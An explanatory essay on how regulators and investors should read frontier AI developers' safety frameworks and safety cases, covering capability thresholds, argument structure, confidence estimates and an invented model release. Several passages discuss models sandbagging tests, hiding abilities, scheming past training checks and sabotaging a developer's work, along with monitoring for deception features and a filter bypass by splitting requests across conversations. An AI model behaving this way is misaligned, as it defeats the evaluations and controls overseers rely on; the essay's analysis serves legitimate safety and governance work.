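# How regulators and investors should read frontier AI developers' safety cases and safety frameworks

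## What are safety frameworks and safety cases?

Safety frameworks and safety cases are documents in which the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models explain how they keep those models from causing severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. These frontier developers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which severe risks it tracks, how it tests for them and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability. In a safety case, the developer argues from evidence that a single system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting.

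System cards and risk reports are related documents. A system card comes out with a model and covers its tests, behaviour and safeguards. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the risk from a developer's models, with the reasoning behind it. Companies use different names for their safety frameworks. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Researchers often call all of these "frontier safety policies".

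### Safety frameworks

A developer writes its framework before the models it will apply to, and revises it as it learns more. The first readers are its own staff, who have to carry out the policy, but developers also publish their frameworks for governments, customers and researchers. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) describes the core idea as "evaluation-gated scaling", in which a company moves on to more capable models only as far as its test results allow. The company names in advance the conditions under which going on without new protections would be too dangerous, usually as capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability. It then commits to adding safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, or to holding back if the safeguards look insufficient. Developers use ability as a stand-in for risk because nobody can directly measure how likely a model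 is to contribute to an attack, but a developer can test whether the model is able to help with one.

OpenAI uses two capability thresholds in each area of risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as ability that could create unprecedented ones. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development. In September 2026, OpenAI classified a model, Astra, as Critical for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

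METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept of such policies in 2023. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its own on 18 December. Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to assess the risks of their models, define thresholds at which a risk would be unacceptable without adequate mitigation, and identify and apply the mitigations. They also promised to publish frameworks covering these steps by the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The commitments were voluntary, as was a similar pledge by seventeen Chinese developers that Pistillo records.

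Four more companies later joined the original sixteen signatories. By December 2025, METR had listed twelve published frameworks, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had none on its list. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve by breaking them down into nine elements.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
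| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection against theft of the weights, the numbers that make a trained model work | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access, and on the model itself, to prevent misuse | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will hold back a release | 9 |
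| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building the model | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate what the model can do | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When, and how often, the company tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Inside and outside oversight of how the company follows the policy | 12 |
| Updating | How and when the company will revise the policy | 12 |

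METR's counts show that a developer has addressed a subject, but the firmness of the wording varies widely. Under capability thresholds, METR includes both Meta, which wrote that it "will stop development" of a model at its critical threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk, and xAI, which described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Most of the frameworks deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself, while Cohere's is largely about more ordinary harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs. The least common element is full elicitation, which matters because weak testing can make a model look less capable than it is, so that it doesn't trigger a threshold it has actually reached.

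Frameworks change often, so a reader should check which version applied when a developer tested a given model. METR's entry for Anthropic is based on version 2.2, which the company has since rewritten. Anthropic's (2026) version history runs from 1.0 to 3.3, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, the fifth version in under five months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, dated 15 April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, though OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds to Astra two weeks later. Google DeepMind's framework was at version 3.0 in METR's December 2025 comparison.

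OpenAI now has two frameworks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In February, Anthropic (2026) still described its policy as a "voluntary framework", even as lawmakers were turning parts of the practice into legal duties.

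### Safety cases

The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, and other hazardous industries adopted them later. AI researchers often borrow the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, under which a safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for one particular use in one particular setting. The ministry also requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) uses a more modest wording, in which the system need only be "acceptably safe" to deploy in its context. Both definitions tie the argument to a context, so a case for a model that answers questions in a chat window does not carry over to the same model once it can run programs on a company's servers.

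The developer writes the safety case because it has the test results and knows the safeguards. It writes the case before a decision, mainly for whoever makes that decision. That person may be an executive choosing whether to release a model, but an engineering team or, eventually, an outside body can use the same kind of document.

The idea came into AI policy mainly through the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In 2024, AISI set out a research programme on safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. It reasoned that existing models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so developers could argue that they were safe from ability tests alone. Once a model has those abilities, its developer needs another reason to believe it is safe, and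 AISI wanted researchers to start working out those reasons early. Anthropic had already included such arguments, which it called "affirmative cases", in its sketch of a higher safety level. Google DeepMind had already made a safety case, tested by a red team (people who try to break the safeguards), one of its levels of protection.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases as a flexible way to assess safety while capabilities, safeguards and scientific understanding are all changing quickly. This flexibility might suit regulators as well as companies. A requirement that developers show their systems are safe, using the best evidence available at the time, would last longer than a fixed list of tests, which would soon be out of date, but it would also leave the assessor with more to judge.

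### System cards and risk reports

The developer publishes a system card when it releases a model, for users, researchers and the press as much as for officials. The important part for a reader of frameworks is the finding on thresholds. OpenAI has committed to publishing its findings under the Preparedness Framework with each frontier release. Those findings are based on two internal documents. The Capabilities Report covers whether the model has crossed a threshold, and the Safeguards Report covers how the protections work and how OpenAI has verified them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, reviews both reports and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. The Safeguards Report is probably the closest thing to a safety case in this arrangement.

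Developers publish system cards when they release models, so the cards can miss risk that builds up across several models or inside the company before any release. For this reason, Anthropic's policy has since February 2026 required Risk Reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say in choosing the company's directors, has been able to request an external review of these reports.

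A finding that a model is below a threshold may not be enough. Just before that change, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research. But it said that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. So it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had committed to do when it launched the previous model.

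Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured much like a safety case. The part on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. The first limitation listed later is that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. Readers can therefore see what the conclusion depends on and where Anthropic thinks it could be wrong. The report also covers harm that could arise from Anthropic's internal use of its models, which outsiders have few other ways to learn about.

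### An invented release

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has trained a model called L3. Under Larkfield's framework, a model reaches the biology threshold if it gives a person with only basic training substantial help in making a known biological weapon. The framework allows Larkfield to release such a model publicly only with safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Larkfield's testers switch off the safeguards and give L3 sets of expert questions. They also run a trial in which one group of biology students plans a difficult but harmless laboratory procedure with L3, and another group plans it with an ordinary search engine. The students with L3 do far better, and the testers conclude that the model has reached the threshold. The safety case therefore has to rest on the safeguards. If L3 had fallen well short of the threshold, the case could have been brief, arguing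 mainly that the model cannot help with a weapon.

The safety team's main claim is that L3, as offered in Larkfield's chat product, does not materially raise the chance that a novice makes a biological weapon. The team supports this with test results for the filters that block dangerous requests, a record of attempts to get round them, and Larkfield's checks on new accounts. An outside red team reviews the case, finds that a user can get past the filters by spreading a request over several conversations, and sends the case back. Larkfield adds monitoring across conversations and repeats the tests. The red team then approves the case, and it goes to the executives, who could still refuse it but decide to release L3.

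On the day it releases L3, Larkfield publishes a system card, reporting that the model reached the threshold and explaining how the testers established this and which safeguards are in place. Some months later it publishes a risk report that covers L3 again, along with a stronger model that so far only its staff use. Then a drug company asks for L3 without the filters. The executives cannot rely on the old safety case for this, because its main claim was about the chat product, so the safety team has to write a new one.

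### From a plan to a decision

The review in this example, with its two chances to send the case back, follows a scheme in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, which Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote for AISI. They see safety cases as a way to put a framework's plans into action. A framework covers the whole organisation and systems that may not exist yet, so somebody still has to show that a particular system meets it. They say this requires a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument connecting the two. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, applies the same idea to the Seoul commitments, where a company that has promised to keep risks below a threshold can use a safety case to show decision-makers that it has done so. Pistillo proposes that developers also revise their frameworks based on what they learn from their safety cases.

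A safety case helps a company respond when something goes wrong. Buhl and colleagues give the example of someone posting a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, on social media. A response team with a safety case can check whether the case's argument already allowed for such a trick, and so whether the existing safeguards are still sufficient. With only the framework, the team would have to reconstruct why the company thought the model safe.

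The same authors acknowledge that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. Researchers do not know how best to specify the main claim, how to quantify confidence in an argument, or how far a test result holds outside the test. A future model might also "sandbag" (deliberately do badly when tested). These admissions deserve some weight because they come from people who are promoting the method.

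In late September 2026, OpenAI described safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, and described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and then to release. Both statements can be true, because a company may well require a safety case before the science can support a rigorous one. A reader who sees the term should therefore find out how complete the argument behind it is.

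### What the two readers must decide

A regulator has to decide whether to permit a system, investigate it further or restrict it. Which of these it can do depends on the law, and its powers may grow. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November 2026 that regulators should be able to block commercial releases, as well as training and deployment inside a company, where they find the risk unacceptable. Developers would have to assess the risks before training began. A regulator with such powers would need the safety case, or something like it, before making its decision, and could not wait for the system card, which is published only when the model is released.

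An investor has to decide whether to hold a developer's shares, and at what price. Public investors have faced this decision about Anthropic since it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the company's framework was relevant to it from the start. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes an amendment to Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that future models might soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI progress, though it had not found that any current model had done so.

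A threshold can cost a developer money, because the safeguards it requires take staff, computing power and time. Raising the standard can also cost money. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safety and security, and HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* gave the share price around the announcement as $99, up 8% on the day. One day's price is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay. An investor may reasonably keep shares in a company whose safety case looks doubtful, if the price is low enough to allow for the doubt. A regulator can't offset the doubt this way, since much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the shares.

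## How does a safety case get from evidence to a conclusion?

A safety case begins with a claim that is too broad to test directly, such as that a model is safe enough to release. The developer breaks this claim into narrower ones until each can be assessed using a test result, a document or an expert's judgement. A reader can then work back up from the evidence and look for unjustified steps. The safety case for L3, a model released by the fictional company Larkfield, is detailed enough to illustrate this method.

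### The parts of the argument

Larkfield's top claim was that L3, when used by novices in its chat product, does not "materially" raise the chance of a biological weapon. The claim did not cover trained microbiologists or stolen copies of L3. "Materially" also needs a definition, because without one Larkfield could reconcile the claim with almost any test result.

A safety case can define unacceptable risk with a number or in words. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, suggest a numerical definition, under which a risk is unacceptable if the chance of losing more than a stated sum of money exceeds a stated percentage. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, used words because they thought that nobody could yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical risk, and that a figure would suggest more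 rigour than the developer had. That caution seems reasonable, but a claim in words lets the developer decide what counts as acceptable, unless somebody else fixes the meaning before the results come in.

The team next splits the top claim into subclaims, a step safety engineers call decomposition. The team might argue that L3's filters block dangerous requests, that if people get past the filters, monitoring catches them before they learn much, and that nobody outside Larkfield can run L3 without these protections. This step works only if the three subclaims cover every way a novice could get help from L3. If the team has overlooked one, the top claim can be false even when all three subclaims are true. The team should therefore write this condition down as a "side-claim".

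Another kind of step, substitution, replaces an untestable claim with a similar, testable one. Larkfield can't observe its future attackers, so it argues instead that the filters withstood a red team. The side-claim is that the red team was about as skilled and persistent as real attackers will be.

The evidence at the base of a safety case can include test scores, expert opinion, company procedures and outside reviews. A claim may look well supported even when this evidence has done little to make it more probable. Barrett and colleagues describe ways to measure the weight of evidence, and the simplest is to compare the probability of the claim before and after taking the evidence into account. If a reader was already 90 per cent sure that a model lacked some ability, and a test result makes her 92 per cent sure, the test has raised her confidence by two percentage points. A further result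 adds most when it is of a different kind from the first and would have been unlikely if the claim were false.

Some claims have no evidence under them, and the developer simply assumes them. The remaining part is the defeater, a specific reason for doubt. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. For Larkfield, this could be a record of a novice who got substantial help from L3.
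- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for example because the red team had only two days.
- An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence alone and attacks the inference. Larkfield's testers had kept each attempt within a single conversation, so their results gave no reason to think the filters would stop a request spread over several.

Engineers usually draw this structure as a tree. In the notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), claims branch down through arguments to evidence, with the side-claims attached to the arguments. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has more symbols. A claim is a "goal" (a rectangle), the reasoning that divides it is a "strategy" (a parallelogram), and a piece of evidence is a "solution". GSN also has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers find it easier to read.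 Both notations make a missing step harder to hide, but an argument drawn in either can still be unsound.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that every step between claims be deductive, so that if the subclaims and the side-claim are true, the claim above them must be true. All the uncertainty is then in the evidence and the side-claims, where a reader can find it.

### Four families of argument

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the main arguments for safety into four categories. It compares the developer to someone who has to show that a robber will not steal a diamond. That person could argue that the robber is an infant, that the robber is in jail, that the robber is not the sort to steal, or that the head of a security service vouches that the diamond is safe.

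| Family | What the developer argues | Evidence the developer needs | What weakens the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause the harm even without safeguards | Failure on tests of dangerous ability, after a serious effort to bring the ability out | The model gains the ability |
| Control | The safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model or its users tried to cause it | Red-team attempts to defeat the safeguards, and proof that the model is secure against theft | The model or its users find strategies that the red team missed |
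| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended | Good behaviour in many situations, and reasons to expect the same after release | Real use differs from the tests, or the good behaviour is a pretence |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe | A record of good judgement by the advisers, and grounds for trusting them | People can no longer check the advisers' work |

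Inability arguments are the simplest family, because the developer can leave safeguards out of them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches one based on a list of "red lines" that the model is unable to cross, but warns that such a case might not be sound even for near-term systems. One difficulty is that the model must remain unable to cross them for as long as the approval lasts, even though users may connect it to new tools or train it further. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task and measuring how far it falls short of the real one.

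In a control argument, the developer assumes that the model or some of its users will try to cause harm, and argues that restrictions and monitoring would stop them. Larkfield's case for L3 is a control argument. It depends on the security of the model's weights, because anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards.

Trustworthiness is harder to show, because a developer can test only a sample of the situations a model will face. Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation in a million. Ten thousand test conversations would have about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the fault, but a hundred million real ones would produce it about a hundred times. Clymer and colleagues suggest borrowing from engineering by arranging several AI systems so that no single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. The developer must then rule out the systems failing together. The most troubling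 cause would be models that behave well only until they have a good opportunity to misbehave. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues thought a convincing trustworthiness argument for advanced systems would probably need fundamental research advances.

Deference has the same problem, since the developer needs a trustworthiness argument for the advisers before anyone can rely on their advice. It is also most useful when people cannot check the advice, for instance when the evidence runs to thousands of pages of technical research. Clymer and colleagues suggest proceeding in small steps, with trusted systems helping to build and assess slightly stronger ones. An error at an early step could presumably carry through to every later one.

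Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments strong for the confidence they can give but weak for "scalability", the range of ability over which an argument still works. To rate as moderate, an argument has to work for systems that can automate at least half of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, in one or more of the world's ten largest economies. A system that useful would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. Useful and dangerous abilities clearly overlap in cybersecurity, because a model that helps a company repair its software has to be able to find the flaws. OpenAI cannot make a cyber inability argument for Astra, because it classified the model as Critical, which is a finding that the model has the ability. Developers can still argue inability for weaker models or for other harms. A single safety case may well combine families of argument, using inability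 for one danger and control for another.

### The cyber inability template from top to bottom

Goemans and colleagues, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, wrote their template as a proof of concept. The claim at the top of the tree covers all of a model's risks together, and they leave it undeveloped. They divide it by type of harm and follow only the cyber branch. Even this first division needs a side-claim that several individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one.

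The claim that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk rests on two subclaims. One is that the model, even without safeguards, would not make attackers more capable at conventional attacks in any realistic setting. The other is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. For conventional attacks, a developer can use past experience to list the main dangers and test for them.

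Each danger on the list becomes a risk model, which specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a person with some technical background but no security expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The AI model counts as dangerous if it lets this person perform as well as someone in the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Goemans and colleagues advise developers to evaluate at least the easiest risk models. They reason that an AI model that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with sophisticated ones.

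The developer tests the risk model indirectly, through proxy tasks, because a direct test would mean attacking real infrastructure. Proxy tasks are safe to run and should predict performance in real attacks. The template has two sets of them, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. Both consist of capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They are easy to mark because the marker only has to check whether the player retrieved the text.

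The developer needs baselines to interpret a model's score, ideally from experiments in which people at each skill level attempt the same tasks with only internet search to help them. In an invented example, apprentices solve 40 per cent of the tasks and non-experts solve 10 per cent. The developer then runs the AI model on the tasks, perhaps with an evaluator watching and giving occasional hints, and it solves 15 per cent. A second team reviews the records for mistakes.

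The argument then goes from the test results to the subclaim about conventional attacks. The model scored below the apprentices, so it is poor at the proxy tasks. The tasks resemble the real work, so it would also be poor at finding and exploiting weaknesses in infrastructure, and therefore could not raise a non-expert to the apprentice's level. If the same holds for the other risk models, and the list of risk models is adequate, the subclaim is true.

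The exact wording matters at each step. In the template, the claim about the test result is that the model did not score *higher* than the apprentice baseline, but the risk model concerns a non-expert who performs *as well as* an apprentice. A model that exactly matched the apprentices would satisfy the claim about the test result and contradict the claim it is meant to support. The mistake is easy to fix, and a reader can find it only because the template has both claims in writing.

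The branch on novel attacks is weaker. A developer can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues rely on three measures after release: monitoring for new kinds of attack, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. Feakins objects that no argument connects this evidence to the claim. This is a good objection because, at best, the three measures show that the developer would notice and limit the harm, not that the model poses no risk.

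Barrett and colleagues try to supply part of the missing argument, though they offer theirs as an illustration and do not think it is strong. The first claim is that the developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, with one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown. The second is that no new kind of attack has ever caused more than a billion dollars of damage in the seven days after its detection, and that attacks made with AI will not either. Writing the argument out made its weak points easy to name. Some past attacks went unnoticed for weeks, executives under commercial pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure, and financial loss is not the only kind of harm.

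### Where the cyber case can break

When a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, the result is weaker evidence than a pass, because a model that passes has the ability and one that fails may still have it. Three of the template's weak points come from this.

The tasks may miss the real threat. Evaluators may feel commercial pressure to choose tasks that the model does badly, and governments keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may not know to test for them. Combining many results into one score can also hide a dangerous strength. The risk model, too, has a gap, because it covers only increases in a person's skill. An expert who gains no skill from a model might still use it to attack a hundred targets in the time one used to take. Goemans and colleagues leave that kind of help, and attacks by AI systems acting alone, to later research.

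Testers may also fail to bring out what the model can do, a problem called weak elicitation. Better instructions, access to tools, software that lets the model work through many steps, and further training on examples can all greatly improve its performance. Where the risk model involves sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep trying such improvements until further effort brings little gain, and an independent reviewer to check the records. Even so, a government's hackers may have better training data than the evaluator, and users may discover new techniques after the release. The main protection is to set the threshold low enough that a moderate improvement would not make the model dangerous.

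The last weak point is that a model may recognise the test and deliberately do badly. A standard check is to train the model on successful examples of the task, which often brings out an ability it had not shown. This check is not conclusive, because the examples may be poor or may not suit the way the model would solve the problem. Clymer and colleagues add that a sufficiently advanced model might be able to resist the training, and that researchers do not understand well when the method works. Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that the models of 2024 could deceive their testers in this way, but applying that judgement to later models would require new evidence.

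### How doubt accumulates

Suppose a conclusion depends on five subclaims, all of which have to be true, and a reader is 95 per cent confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, so that the truth of one has no bearing on the others, she can multiply:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

A reader should be about 77 per cent confident that the whole argument holds. Even though each of the five steps looks safe on its own, there is nearly a one-in-four chance that at least one is false.

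Assuming independence is often unrealistic. If one team ran all the tests, a mistake in one result makes mistakes in the others more likely. However the subclaims are connected, the chance that at least one is false can't be more than the sum of their individual chances of being false. With five subclaims at 5 per cent each, that sum is 25 per cent, so confidence in the argument is at least 75 per cent. It falls that low only if no two subclaims could be false together. If all five would be true or false together, confidence stays at 95 per cent.

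Barrett and colleagues apply both methods, which they call "product" and "sum of doubts", to the seven-day shutdown claim, one small part of one branch of a cyber case. (They list independence as an assumption of both, but the sum of doubts gives a valid minimum without it.) The claim has seven components: three pieces of evidence and four side-claims. With illustrative confidences of 60 to 90 per cent in each, the product is about 17 per cent. The sum of doubts gives a figure below zero, so it sets no useful minimum. To reach 95 per cent overall by either method, a developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in every component.

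These figures measure confidence in the argument for a model's safety, and the model can be safe even if that argument fails. A developer can raise overall confidence by supporting one claim with two separate arguments. If two independent arguments each have an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that at least one holds is 96 per cent. The gain is smaller if both could fail for the same reason, for example because they rely on filters trained on the same data.

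### Stating how confident the developer is

Barrett and colleagues propose stating the claim and the confidence in it separately for decision-makers. A weather forecaster, for example, may predict a sunny day and also know that such predictions are right 19 times out of 20. A developer could likewise claim that a model poses no cyber risk at all but have little confidence in that claim, or make a more modest claim with more confidence. A reader needs to know both the claim and the confidence in it to compare two safety cases.

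Their method comes from Assurance 2.0, an approach to safety cases by the engineers Bloomfield and Rushby. The developer first builds the positive argument, then searches for defeaters and tries to answer them, and finally decides whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept. Until the developer resolves a defeater or accepts it as a minor doubt, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top one, however high a percentage the developer gives for its confidence.

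Barrett and colleagues also suggest that the team first address defeaters that threaten the logic, then those that could force the largest changes. The team then ranks the rest by how likely they are to stand, how much answering them would raise confidence, and how much effort that would take.

Barrett and colleagues tried using a panel of language models in place of human experts to estimate how likely a defeater is to stand. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played roles such as economist or policy analyst and revised their estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters, meaning they were closer to how often events actually happened. The panel then assessed eight defeaters from the cyber template. It gave seven of them, including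 the one about developers' reluctance to shut a model down, a 62 to 73 per cent chance of standing. It gave a 19 per cent chance to the eighth, that a model might scheme its way past the training check.

The estimates hardly changed when Barrett and colleagues repeated the exercise. That shows consistency, but fifty copies of one model are likely to have the same blind spots. The Metaculus questions had known answers, whereas most of these defeaters do not. The panel may be useful for deciding which doubts to investigate first, but it is poor evidence that a case is sound.

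For executives, who may have little technical background, Barrett and colleagues recommend a chart with separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the agreement among outside experts and the numerical confidence. In their example the numerical confidence is low, and they expect an executive to ask why. The evaluator would add a signed statement saying which doubts they explored and what evidence would disprove the claim. Barrett and colleagues also advise telling executives that there is a 10 per cent chance of harm, rather than a 90 per cent chance that nothing will go wrong, because people take more risks when they hear the second version.

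Many safety practitioners distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed numerical methods negatively and one positively. They also cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that some methods gave implausible results and that proponents had mostly illustrated the methods with examples without testing whether they worked. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little meaning to the absolute figures and use them to compare versions of an argument.

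Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that every extra claim with any doubt attached lowers the total, so a thorough case can score worse than a careless one that leaves out its assumptions. Assurance 2.0 lets the assessor correct for this by adjusting the figures by hand, but the result then depends on who adjusts them. A regulator that set a minimum percentage could reward developers for leaving out assumptions. It seems better to use the numbers to identify which component contributes most to the doubt, and then ask what the developer is doing about it.

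### The BIG argument

The cyber template covers one model and one kind of catastrophe. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) think this is too narrow. They are all at the University of York and come from safety engineering for machines and hospitals. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety alongside other values such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the technical evidence with the social setting, and a grounded case follows established safety practice, such as starting from specific hazards.

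They set out the argument in GSN as linked modules. The top level is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system, who bears the risk and whether the distribution is fair. One requirement is that no group should bear risk without any benefit. The next level covers the whole system in which the AI works, including its operators and back-up equipment. The lowest level covers the AI models themselves, with one module for models built for a specific purpose and another for general-purpose models. The cyber template would fit into the general-purpose module.

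One of their examples is a satellite that uses AI to spot wildfires. Its safety requirements come from what could go wrong on the ground, where the emergency services might miss a fire or go to one that doesn't exist. The system must therefore identify 95 per cent of the active fires in the satellite's images, alert the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting, and raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. A test of the image model alone could measure its accuracy but not whether the alert would arrive in time.

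Habli and colleagues apply the same reasoning to frontier models. A model that explains how to make a weapon causes no harm unless somebody has the intention and materials to use the explanation. They conclude that a developer should look for protections outside the model as well as inside it. This is a fair criticism of cases that consist only of test scores, but it applies less well to the cyber template, in which each risk model already includes an attacker and a target.

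The wider scope also creates difficulties. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into requirements an engineer can check. The developer of a general-purpose model also cannot know every system its customers will build. The modules let a customer write the argument about the system and rely on the developer's argument about the model, but both arguments could then miss a hazard that arises from how the model and the system interact.

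Balancing benefits against risks may also cause problems. Goemans and colleagues leave benefits out of their template and assume that someone outside the case has already taken them into account in setting the acceptable level of risk. The BIG argument includes the trade-off in the case, which makes it visible but also gives the writer more room to offset a severe risk with a promised benefit. For catastrophic harms, a regulator might reasonably prefer to set the limit on risk itself.

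Feakins supports the broader, whole-system approach and criticises AI safety cases for starting too late in development, a point on which there is more to learn from older industries. Habli also co-authored that paper, so it is not independent support for BIG. Critics have pointed to a lack of robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating, a larger gap that affects the cyber template just as much. Habli and colleagues acknowledge this gap and accept that industries have adopted safety cases mainly because the idea seems sensible.

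## Are these documents forecasts, promises, proofs of rigour or invitations to challenge?

Whether safety cases work depends partly on what readers think they are for. A developer can assert three kinds of thing in a safety case or a framework: how its system will behave, what the company will do, and how carefully it has thought about both. Developers often assert all three in one sentence. Suppose Larkfield's case for L3 includes the line "Monitoring will catch users who spread a dangerous request over several conversations, and we will suspend their accounts within an hour." The first half is a prediction about the system, and the second is a commitment by the company. By including the line, Larkfield also claims to have looked for ways round its filters and dealt with the one it found.

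A reader would check the prediction against usage records, check the commitment against what Larkfield's staff did, and judge the thinking by reading the argument. These checks can give different results, because monitoring might work by luck after a careless test, and a careful team can still be wrong. Each kind of assertion gives a way to read the whole document, as a forecast, a promise or a proof of rigour. The document can also be read as an invitation to challenge, written mainly so that other people can attack the developer's reasoning.

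### Forecasts

A safety case can naturally be read as a prediction that the harm will not happen. Officials need some idea of how likely a disaster is when they decide whether to permit a model, and so do investors when they decide what to pay for the developer's shares. In a 2024 set of sketches for future safety cases, Anthropic wrote that the conclusion should be "ideally a bound on the probability of catastrophe" from training or deploying a system, meaning a figure that the probability does not exceed.

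The sketches concern a hypothetical model whose developer can no longer rely on an inability argument. The model may be able to sabotage the company's work, hide its abilities until after release, or undermine the checks on it. In the first sketch, researchers look for patterns of activity inside the model, called features, that accompany deception or harmful planning. Software monitors the model for these features during use and ends the session if a highly worrying one appears.

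The researchers also check for sandbagging by running the same tests twice. They adjust the model's internal activity so that it is confident it is being tested in one run and confident nobody is watching in the other. A model that scores much better when it believes nobody is watching has probably been holding back. Finally, they build several deliberately misaligned models and check that the features identify them.

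Every result in the sketch is imaginary. Anthropic set no target level of risk and gave no figures for the bound. It thought none of its sketches fully succeeded and stated that nothing in them was a commitment or a plan.

Even if a developer did publish a figure, a reader could hardly score it. Suppose a developer claims that each release has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and then makes 30 releases without one. If every release carries the same risk *p*, independently of the others, the chance of 30 clean releases is (1 − *p*)³⁰. To see which values of *p* the record excludes at 95 per cent confidence, the reader looks for the value at which so clean a record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

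(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The record rules out only rates above about 10 per cent per release, so it is consistent with both the claimed rate and one fifty times higher.

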